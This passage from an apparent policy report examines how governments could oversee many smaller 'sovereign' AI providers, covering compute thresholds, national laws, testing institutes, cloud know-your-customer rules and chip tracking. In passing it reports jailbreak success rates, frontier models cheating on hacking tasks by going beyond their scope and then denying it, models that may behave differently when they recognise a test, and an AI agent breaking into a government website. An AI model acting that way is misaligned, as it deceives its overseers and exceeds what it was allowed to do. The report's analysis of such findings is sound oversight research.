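The difference between 4 and 50 percent is too large to be chance, though the one between 0.8 and 1.1 percent could easily be. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places among the 20 tested. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results, lists open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst, though still better than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

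A developer's size doesn't explain these scores. Google is far bigger than Anthropic or OpenAI, and its models range from 8 to 63 percent. Nvidia is among the most valuable companies in the world, but its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst of the 24 models ranked in a public contest that Gray Swan held in November. Attackers broke its safeguards in 11.4 percent of attempts, compared with 0.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, which had the lowest rate.

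Good scores on one test also don't make a developer safe. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Britain's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The institute counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of its task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. It used another AI model to read the records and warns that this probably missed some cases, so the true rates may be higher.

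These results are better evidence about the effect of size than of sovereignty, because the developers named in them are all American or Chinese. They still matter to sovereign providers that adapt an open-weight model, because if that model often cheats, the provider will probably have to spend its own money to correct it. A provider that licenses a closed model that cheats less avoids much of that work but depends more on its supplier.

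Some developers from smaller countries have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. They included Mistral, Cohere, South Korea's Naver, and two Emirati organisations, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes Falcon. By March 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Nine were American, and the others were Cohere, Naver and G42. Three is few compared with the dozens of countries that have sovereign AI projects.

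G42 may have published because it needs American chips and has to reassure the US government about how it will use them. If so, dependence on a foreign supplier led to a better safety practice, and a more independent provider would have felt less pressure to publish.

A framework is also only a statement of intent. Google, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) were all among METR's twelve, and all three have since released models that did badly in Gray Swan's tests. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded companies on a broader range of practices in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta and xAI received grades in the D range, as did the Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Meta could have afforded every safety measure on the institute's list, so a lack of money doesn't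 explain its low grade.

A lack of money does limit safety testing at the smallest developers. A safety team of ten people at $100,000 each costs $1 million a year, about a third of what India's sovereign AI firms have raised on average. Such a firm can run free public tests, but it can't pay thousands of people to attack its model, and it may not have anyone who can tell a harmless failure from a serious one. The free tests may be enough for a chatbot that answers questions about train times, but for one that advises patients, the customer or the government would have to pay for the tests the firm can't afford.

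## Do national laws and agencies reach smaller providers?

If a small developer can't pay for serious safety tests, a legislature could require them and a public institute could run them, but neither happens much yet. The laws written for the strongest models exempt nearly every sovereign developer. Other laws apply to particular uses of AI, regardless of the model, but governments have postponed them or barely enforce them. Public testers can download any open-weight model, but few testers can make a developer do anything.

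### Who the laws for the strongest models cover

Nobody knows how dangerous a model will be until it exists, so legislators use training computation as a rough proxy for danger. They set a regulatory threshold, an amount of computation or revenue above which a developer's legal duties begin. The EU applies its strictest duties from 10²⁵ operations. South Korea uses 10²⁶, which The Asia Business Daily traces to an American national security memorandum. California and New York also use 10²⁶, but they apply their full duties only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

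The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Start | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models that generate text, speech, images or video, as a rule above 10²³ operations | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
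| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; the Commission can add others | Also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, secure it against attack | As above | As above |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations; full duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
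| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report critical incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to the two above, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Start of 2027 | – |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 32 | At least 10²⁶ operations, state-of-the-art technology and a risk of broad, serious harm | Assess and reduce risks, monitor and respond to incidents, submit the results to the science ministry | 22 January 2026 | 30 million won (about $20,300) |

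South Korea's rule is the narrowest, because a model must meet all three conditions (김, 2026, *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*). Its fines are also the lowest. The ministry can fine a company only if it has ignored an order to fix the problem (Slashdot, *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*). The EU can restrict access to a model as well as fine its developer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Illinois has the strictest rule on outside checks. Its act, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

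In July 2025, the EU also published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all developers, but its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Google and Mistral signed the code, while Meta, whose Llama is the most common base for national models, refused to sign.

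A revenue test makes sense for start-ups but fits sovereign developers poorly. SK Telecom, which led the development of South Korea's A.X K1, earns far more than $500 million a year, so only the computation test exempts it from the American laws. A public laboratory, by contrast, could train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and still avoid California's full duties because it has almost no revenue.

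### How far A.X K1 is below the thresholds

A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training a language model at six operations per parameter per token. The model needs about two operations per parameter to predict a token, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. A.X K1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many parts. It has 519 billion parameters, but only 33 billion are active for any one token. With about 10 trillion tokens of training data, the total is

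6 × (33 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a fiftieth of the South Korean and American thresholds. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) contains enough detail to check the figure in other ways.

| Method | Operations |
|---|---|
| 33 billion active parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| The same, with the 9.26 trillion tokens in the three described stages | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
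| SK Telecom's planned budget: 1,024 chips for 75 days at 384 trillion operations a second | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,536 chips for 73 days at the best measured speed, 302 trillion a second | 2.9 × 10²⁴ |
| All 519 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 31 × 10²⁴ |

The fourth row is an upper limit, because training began on fewer chips and at lower speeds. It also shows that the estimate of 4 × 10²⁴, which assumes 400 trillion operations a second, is too high. The last row is wrong, because the model doesn't use most of those parameters for a given token. But an official who made that mistake would put the model above the EU's threshold.

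The rule of thumb leaves out the computation used for failed runs, handling long texts, training after the main run, and writing synthetic training data. Even if a model as large as A.X K1 had written all 10 trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, this would add only a third to the estimate. The true figure would have to be five times the estimate to matter in Europe and fifty times the estimate to matter in South Korea.

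A bigger problem than the arithmetic is that a model can improve greatly while using less training computation, which is all the threshold measures. In August 2026 SK Telecom published A.X K2, which has the same number of active parameters as A.X K1 but was trained on fewer tokens, 8.5 trillion. That gives about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, 15 percent less than for A.X K1. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) shows that scores rose from 1.0 to 45.8 percent on Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and from 8.3 to 27.8 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects. The company credits better data, some of which came from stronger open models whose own training isn't counted in the total. A regulator who looked only at computation would conclude that A.X K2 needs slightly less attention than A.X K1.

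Solar Open 2, another South Korean model, illustrates the same point. It has 15 billion active parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, so its training took about 9 × 10²³ operations. Its developer's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) finds that the model essentially matches DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model more than six times its size, on Korean office work.

### Is the exemption a gap?

Leaving out models like these is sensible at present where the concern is catastrophic misuse. On Terminal Bench, which tests how well a model can use a computer's command line, SK Telecom's A.X K2 scores 36 percent and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.6 scores 66 percent. A criminal who wants an AI agent can already download Kimi K2.6, so requiring SK Telecom to study the risks of bioweapons and large cyberattacks would cost money and protect few people.

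This could change quickly. At A.X K2's pace, a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 30,000 of the same Nvidia chips, rather than 512, for 70 days. South Korea's science minister expects the country to receive 260,000 chips, so a developer there could cross the national threshold by using a fraction of them for one model. The greater worry is that a developer will build a model with a dangerous ability without crossing the threshold. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) calls computation thresholds blunt and argues for oversight based on performance. The EU partly addresses this by allowing the Commission to designate a model below 10²⁵ operations. In South Korea, one of nine amendment bills introduced between 22 June and 3 August 2026 would let the state designate high-risk models, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026).

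For everyday harms such as bad medical advice, the number of people who rely on a model is a much better measure of risk than the computation used to train it. SK Telecom (2025) promoted A.X K1 as a model for "AI for Everyone", building on services with 20 million users in a country of about 52 million people.

Lawmakers have tried to cover such harms with rules based on use. South Korea's act sets separate duties for "high-impact" AI in ten sectors, such as health care, regardless of model size. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists among these duties a plan to protect users, a way for humans to intervene, and records of the operator's safety measures. A hospital chatbot based on A.X K1 could therefore be subject to these duties even though the model is exempt from Article 32.

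These rules are hardly working yet. The ministry is deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* finds that the act gives little detail about which organisations in the supply chain have which duties. Ten months after the act took effect, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, said that it was still unclear who must do what and that victims lacked a good way to get redress when an AI agent causes an accident, 김 (2026) reports in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*.

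Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Act's rules for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, a sovereign provider has to tell people that they are talking to a machine and obey the Act's bans on certain practices. Data protection and medical device law still apply. But the AI Act doesn't yet require anyone to test whether a welfare office's chatbot gives correct advice.

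### Models adapted from larger ones

Most sovereign developers start from somebody else's model, and the thresholds are poorly suited to adapted models. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 generally treat an organization that adapts a model as the developer of a new one only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest Llama 3.1 model. A ministry that adapted it would have to use about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, over six times what A.X K1 took, before the rule applied, although removing the model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that computation.

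The original developer still has duties for the original model, and some of the work it does to meet them helps everyone who adapts that model. If Google tests Gemma for the European market, a national laboratory in Africa that adapts Gemma benefits even if its own country has no such law. But the many national models based on Llama start from the safety work of Meta, which rejected the EU's code of practice.

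California's law is worded differently and counts later fine-tuning together with the original training run. On one reading, a small company that fine-tunes an open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations becomes a frontier developer itself, although with lighter duties if its revenue is under $500 million. The law would then cover many more adapters, including some who only taught a model a local language.

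Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers, is even harder to catch. SK Telecom calls A.X K1 a "Teacher Model" for smaller models. A small model can gain some of its teacher's abilities this way with very little computation of its own. A better trigger for legal duties might be whether an adaptation changed what the model can do or what it refuses, which a laboratory can test cheaply by running the same questions before and after.

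### What governments ask of the projects they fund

A government that pays for a model doesn't need a threshold to impose safety conditions, because it can put them in the contract. The best-documented programme suggests that governments care more about other conditions.

In January 2026 South Korea's science ministry eliminated two of the five teams in its national model project, those led by Naver Cloud and NC AI, and planned to recruit one more, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* reports that Naver Cloud failed the project's "sovereignty" requirement because it had borrowed the weights for an encoder, the component that turns input such as images into a form the model can process. The state also scored the teams on a benchmark. Its subjects included mathematics, knowledge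 and long-form comprehension, and A.X K1 tied for first place with 9.2 points out of 10, according to Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *SKT Consortium Advances to Phase 2 of Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project* (2026). No team is known to have lost its place over safety.

SK Telecom's report on A.X K1 lists seven categories of test, none of them safety. For A.X K2, however, the company sorted safety prompts into 50 combinations of subject and task, wrote guidance for each, and used another model to score answers to hostile prompts on nine aspects of safety. About 83,000 of the 9 million examples in one stage of training, or 0.9 percent, concerned safety. That share doesn't measure the quality of the safety work, but the work shows that a sovereign developer can take safety seriously without a law forcing it to.

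In November 2026 South Korea's national AI strategy committee set up seven task forces with deadlines. One has until June 2027 to find ten ways to prepare the national plan for superintelligence. Another has until March to design security checks for AI and at least three scenarios for failures in AI data centres. The group responsible for a "full-stack" Korean AI industry has to test ten combinations of domestic models and chips and deploy three services in at least five places. 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, also notes that the AI Basic Act excludes defence and national security, for which the committee wants a separate law. Governments are especially likely to insist on sovereign models in those areas.

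Other countries' plans differ in how they treat safety. CSET lists safety frameworks among the things the IndiaAI Mission funds, along with computing power, datasets, start-ups and training. Singapore relies on foreign technology but tries to keep control of governance, data and applications. Britain's AI plan classifies computing power by owner and location, and in its 2025 defence review Britain promises to innovate "at a wartime pace", according to Chatham House. The EU's plan promotes "trustworthy" AI as a European value.

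Chatham House examined the strategies of 16 middle powers, the EU, the United States and China, and sorted their motives for sovereign AI into six groups. None of the six is protection from dangers that all countries share. The finding concerns why states build AI, and a state can handle safety through other policies. Britain, for example, has one of the strongest AI testing institutes in the world.

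The workshop memo from Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment gives some reasons for the omission. Stanford FSI explains that people in many countries can more easily see other risks, such as the loss of informal jobs or lower pay for the work their country contributes to global industries. Many programmes also lack the money and expertise to carry out their existing plans, let alone add testing. Fear of losing access to American technology also contributes to the omission. Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, reports that South Korea's AI policy chief, Ha Jung-woo, defended home-grown models in August by warning that American export controls could return at any time.

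A country also has a weak economic incentive to test its model for cross-border dangers, because it pays the whole cost while most of the benefit goes to foreigners. Its ministers get little credit for preventing attacks abroad.

The memo suggests that priorities could change once powerful models cause serious damage across borders. Australia may be an early case. Its government disclosed that OpenAI had told it in September 2026 about an AI agent that broke into a government website. Two months later, the government announced plans for a law with independent evaluations, compulsory incident reports and a dedicated regulator. It has not yet decided which companies the law will cover.

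### What national institutes can do

Several countries have an AI safety or security institute, but the institutes differ greatly in funding and legal power. The budgets in the table are from when the institutes began, so they give only a rough idea of the institutes' resources today.

| Body | Staff or money | Power over developers | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 36 staff in its evaluation unit | Can demand documents and access, order changes or withdrawal, and fine | Can demand them |
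| Britain's AI Security Institute | £100 million at launch in 2023 | None by law | Yes, by agreement |
| America's CAISI | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | None of its own | Yes, with five companies that agreed to it |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | 42 models tested by August 2026 | No legal channel for early access | None so far |
| Canada's AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | None by law | No published case |

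The EU has by far the most legal power. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can request information (Article 91), evaluate a model and demand access to it (Article 92), order a company to act (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained these powers. Enforcement began with a team of 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

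Europe's system is weakest at overseeing the smallest providers. The AI Office mostly deals with the developers of general-purpose models, and member states are responsible for enforcement among the hospitals, banks and small companies that use those models. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority was their contact point, although the deadline was August 2025.

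Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) found that South Korea's institute had tested all 42 models after release, because no law or procedure lets it receive one earlier. The ministry replied that South Korea leads in publishing results and that Britain had published only two such evaluations, both with the United States. That count is too low, since Britain's institute has published its own results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Testing a model after release helps people decide whether to use it, but can't stop anyone from downloading the weights.

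America's plans have the same weakness. On 4 August White House officials and companies discussed giving government testers up to 30 days with the most advanced closed models before release. They also discussed leaving out open-weight models, which most national laboratories publish or adapt. Testing before release matters more for open-weight models because the developer can't withdraw them afterwards.

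In a small country without an institute, universities can still test open-weight models and read what the British and American testers found, but they have no right to look at logs, training data or unreleased models. A government could include that right in its funding contracts at almost no cost.

### Do companies flee strict rules, or do the rules spread?

Developers could undermine any national law by moving to countries with weaker rules, but there is little evidence that AI developers move to escape safety rules. It is hard to find one that has openly moved its headquarters for that reason. One explanation is that moving doesn't help much. The EU's law covers foreign companies if they offer AI systems in Europe or if organisations there use their systems' output. South Korea's law covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry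 of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

Companies have instead kept products out of strict markets. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models for images and text in the EU because it found the regulators unpredictable. This protects Europeans from the product but doesn't protect people elsewhere, and it gives European governments another reason to want their own models.

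Small foreign companies can sometimes avoid oversight without relocating. South Korea requires a foreign AI company with no local office to appoint a representative if it has at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in total revenue, 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in AI revenue, or a million daily users in the country. A company that has already been fined for disobeying the ministry may also need one. The law may still apply to other companies without a local office, but the ministry has nobody in the country to summon.

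A sovereign provider that sells only at home has no reason to move, because its own government writes the rules. The more likely danger is that governments weaken those rules to help their national companies. South Korea describes its approach as "minimum regulation", and its committee decided in November to clarify existing duties before adding new ones. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI. Both decisions are consistent with governments competing to be lenient, but there are innocent explanations too. Companies can't follow rules they don't understand, and members of South Korea's parliament had introduced 477 bills that mention AI in 29 months, nearly five times the monthly rate of the previous parliament.

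The opposite force is often called the Brussels effect. A company may follow the EU's rules everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, and other governments may copy the rules. There is good evidence for the copying. IAPP describes South Korea's act as following the EU's, and its rules on labelling AI content are largely similar. New York and Illinois followed California. But the copies can be weaker. South Korea set its threshold ten times higher than the EU's and its maximum fine hundreds of times lower.

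The evidence that companies carry European rules abroad is weaker. More than 180 organisations have signed the EU's code on labelling AI-generated content, but this doesn't show that they label it outside the EU. A provider that serves only Kazakhstan has no European sales to protect, so strict foreign rules can affect it mainly through its base model, and only to the extent that it keeps the model's safeguards.

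Different laws could also serve as experiments. California gives companies 15 days to report a critical incident and New York gives them 72 hours, so in a few years officials may be able to see whether the shorter deadline produces earlier warnings or just worse reports. Illinois will show what yearly audits find. There are almost no results yet, because the New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect, South Korea has suspended most enforcement, and the EU's powers over general-purpose models are four months old. None of these laws will produce much evidence about smaller developers, who are exempt from the duties being compared.

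Countries without enough testers of their own could license private ones. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models such a market. Each private regulator first decides whether to pay for good detection methods, and AI companies see this before they decide how careful to be. If the government pays regulators only for each unsafe company they catch, a good regulator earns nothing because it deters companies from being unsafe. It then stops investing in detection, and the companies become careless again. In the model, the market works better if the government pays every regulator except those that missed something they should have found.

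That result is relevant to Illinois, where the value of an audit will depend on what happens to an auditor who misses a problem. But it comes from a model that assigns companies to regulators, whereas a real company might choose the most lenient one. The better payment scheme also depends on a government that can discover what the auditors missed, which would be very difficult for a small state that hires private testers because it has none of its own.

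## Can chip supply, shared tests and joint rules make many providers easier to oversee?

A state with few testers of its own could rely on checks done by others if its AI providers have enough in common with providers elsewhere. Most providers run on Nvidia chips, and many rent from the same clouds or adapt the same few base models. If overseers worked through those shared suppliers, or through tests and rules that many countries accept, supervising fifty providers might be little harder than supervising five.

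### Checks on who rents computing power

Know-your-customer rules, which banks have followed for decades, make a company verify who its customers are and, in some cases, report suspicious ones. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed such a rule for companies that rent out computing power. The US government would set a threshold of training computation, and these companies would have to check any customer about to cross it. Egan and Heim suggested a starting threshold of roughly the computation used to train GPT-4, which would have covered only a handful of models at the time.

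A provider can apply the threshold without reading anything, because it already bills by the chip-hour and can multiply those hours by the speed of the chips. That calculation puts South Korea's A.X K1 at no more than 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the proposed threshold.

A customer above the threshold would have to give the provider its registration papers, the names of its directors, and the identity of anyone who controls it or owns at least a quarter of it. The provider would check these against government registers, ask what the computing power was for, and find out whether the customer planned to sublet it. It would then watch for changes, such as a customer that had promised to run a model but seemed to be training one. It would refuse customers the government had barred and report those who fit a high-risk profile set by the government, for example because the source of their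 money was unclear or because they wanted far more computing power than leading models need. Egan and Heim add that identity checks would make it harder for an AI system that had escaped control to rent machines for copies of itself.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives compute providers a larger role. It compares them to airlines, which keep passenger records, verify identities and turn away people who break the rules. Compute providers would protect models from theft, keep records of large computing jobs, verify what customers tell regulators, and cut off customers who break the law. For instance, they could confirm the size of a training run that a developer had reported.

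Heim and colleagues think providers can probably already tell from billing and hardware data how much computation a job used and whether it trained a model or ran one. But a provider can't tell what data went into the training, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code and data. Confidential computing might one day let customers prove these facts without revealing the rest of their code and data. The analysis covers what should be technically possible, and no regulator has yet tried the whole scheme.

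### What sovereign clouds do to the scheme

A high threshold leaves out most national clouds. At the best speed SK Telecom measured, completing 10²⁵ operations in 90 days would take about 4,300 of its chips. The Abu Dhabi cloud, with more than 4,000 newer and faster chips, could do this, but few other national projects could. Running a model takes far fewer chips. Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models, fits into the memory of ten chips once compressed. Egan and Heim excluded running models from their scheme, and they accept that some specialised models trained with little computation already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons. Their scheme would therefore give early warning of a new frontier developer but reveal almost nothing about what dozens of small hosts do.

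Customers can also stay under a threshold by splitting their orders. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and people avoided this by making several smaller ones, until Congress made that a crime. A developer that needs 10²⁵ operations could buy a fifth of them from each of five clouds. Splitting one training run between distant sites is slow, because the chips constantly exchange data, but related jobs such as writing synthetic training data are easy to move. Egan and Heim want providers to share information to detect split orders. They warn that American competition law may restrict this even among American companies, and sharing would be harder still among fifty clouds under different laws.

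State ownership causes a different problem, because the government may own both a national data centre and its main customer. In other projects, the developer owns its chips, so there is no cloud customer to check. SK Telecom, for example, bought the chips that trained A.X K1, so no cloud company could run checks. Both proposals would extend the duties to organisations that use their own machines. A state would then have to report either to itself or to a foreign government, and a country that built a data centre to escape American control is unlikely to agree to foreign reporting.

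Another objection, cited by Goemans and colleagues, is that know-your-customer rules for clouds conflict with privacy law. They also note that nobody has investigated in depth whether cloud-level oversight is feasible. Egan and Heim can fairly answer that counting chip-hours exposes no customer data, but their list of possible checks also includes the home addresses of a company's owners and large flows of data to or from a country of concern. A European ministry might not want an American provider to pass that information on to Washington.

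Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme needs many countries to adopt it, since customers could otherwise move to countries with looser rules. They also expect the scheme could make American clouds harder to sell to foreign governments. A purely American rule might therefore push customers toward the sovereign clouds it doesn't cover.

Banking offers a way around this problem. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes common standards against money laundering. Each country enforces the standards through its own laws, and the task force names countries that don't, so that other countries treat customers from those places with more suspicion. National financial intelligence units, 166 of them by Egan and Heim's count, share what they find. Oversight can evidently cover very many firms this way, but it is expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate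 that financial institutions worldwide spent $274 billion on compliance in 2022. This kind of oversight also took years to work. American regulators barely enforced the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and banks largely ignored them until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

### Where the American rules stand

The United States came close to adopting a limited version of the duty Egan and Heim proposed for cloud providers. An executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make American compute providers identify their foreign customers and report when one trained a highly capable model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA's entry for it, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, now lists it as defunct. No general duty of that kind appears to have replaced it.

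Rules for chips are further along, but they are mostly about China. A regulation from January 2025 would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy and attached security conditions to large orders, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. Congress has since been working on the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible methods: inspecting data centres, having companies attest to where the chips are, and making the chips send a signal.

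A chip's response time can prove roughly where it is, because no signal travels faster than light. Data travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Frankfurt within 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of Frankfurt and can't be in Shanghai.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, so the only evidence is Foster's account.

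The Chip Security Act may soon become law. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach three such bills. The main one would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act was among the three candidates in November and is probably in the package, which Congress has yet to pass.

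Location checks would help overseers find large undeclared clusters, but not supervise how declared clusters are used, because a chip in Abu Dhabi sends the same signal whether it is translating contracts or writing malware. Air-gapped systems can't respond to checks sent over the internet, so officials would need inspections or written assurances for these systems, which are already the hardest to monitor. Foreign buyers will also notice that the checks reveal the locations of their data centres to the US government.

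### Twenty evaluations a year

When there are more developers, the most obvious difficulty is testing all their models. Suppose an institute can carry out 20 full evaluations a year. If five developers release four models each, it can test them all. If fifty developers release two each, it can test only 20 of the 100 models.

Four more institutes of the same size would raise capacity to 100 models, enough to test the whole list if they agreed how to divide it. If each of the five instead picked 20 models at random, the chance that all of them missed a given model would be 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, so together they would cover 67 percent of the list on average. In practice they would cover less, because every institute wants to test the famous models.

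One institute can also cover more models by using what they have in common. Suppose 60 of the 100 models are adaptations of six base models, and a short check of an adaptation takes a tenth of the work of a full evaluation. The six base models need six full evaluations, and the 60 short checks take as much work as six more, which leaves eight full evaluations for the 40 models trained from scratch.

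| Arrangement | Models a year | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers, one institute | 20 | 100% |
| Fifty developers, one institute | 100 | 20% |
| Fifty developers, five institutes choosing at random | 100 | 67% on average |
| Fifty developers, five institutes dividing the list | 100 | 100% |
| Fifty developers, one institute that tests base models first | 100 | 68%, mostly by short checks |

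Fully testing every model may not be worth the money. If ten of the 100 models are dangerous, an institute that tests 20 at random will find two of them on average. Suppose it instead spends a quarter of its capacity on quickly screening all 100 and fully tests the 15 that look most worrying. If eight of the dangerous models are among those 15, it finds four times as many for the same money. The gain depends on how well the screening picks out dangerous models. Training computation would be a poor measure to screen by, since A.X K2 improved greatly on its predecessor while using less of it. A short test of hacking and biology skills would be better, though it would miss a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

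All of these figures apply only if the institute can get access to the models. For closed models, and for any model before release, that requires the developer's consent or a law.

### Accepting another country's tests

Governments have had a body for dividing this work since November 2024, when ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Kenya, launched a network of AI safety institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In an early joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on one of Meta's Llama models and found that small differences in method could change the results. The American and British test of Kimi K3 shows that joint testing works for two rich countries that trust each other. The network cannot make a developer cooperate, and there is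 little sign so far that its members divide the world's models among themselves.

Mutual recognition would go further, because each country would accept the others' results as if they were its own. A developer would face one evaluation instead of ten, and a country without an institute could rely on those of other countries. About thirty countries already do this for the security of computer products, under an agreement called the Common Criteria. Some members test products and others only accept the certificates, an arrangement that would roughly suit a small state. But since 2014 the members have mostly limited automatic recognition to the less demanding levels of testing, because they still want to check the most important products themselves.

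AI models would be a harder case, because hosts can change them after the test. Scores also vary between assessments, as GLM-5.2's did on the Chrome hacking test, which would matter if a legal limit fell between the two results. A bigger worry is that an institute may go easy on a company its own government funds. Countries could address this by agreeing that another country's institute must run the deciding test of a national champion.

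### The Paris Call and the White House Accord

Two agreements from the autumn of 2026 could have filled some of these gaps. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the first, which the Élysée published on 9 November as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. That repository could be the most useful item in the declaration for a country with no testers. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and to be able to shut down models "within their control". The second phrase excludes every open-weight model after release. Developers only acknowledge the risk of people stripping out safeguards and the importance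 of addressing it.

Sources differ on who signed the declaration. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the leaders of nine countries, including Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. Stanciuc also notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says it lacks enforcement power.

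President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have internal controls, a team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from all of them, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties, and the companies left the question of turning it into law for later.

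Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties, doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, and doesn't require them to publish what the auditors find. It therefore doesn't change the race between laboratories. Gan's model can't predict whether the audits would be any good.

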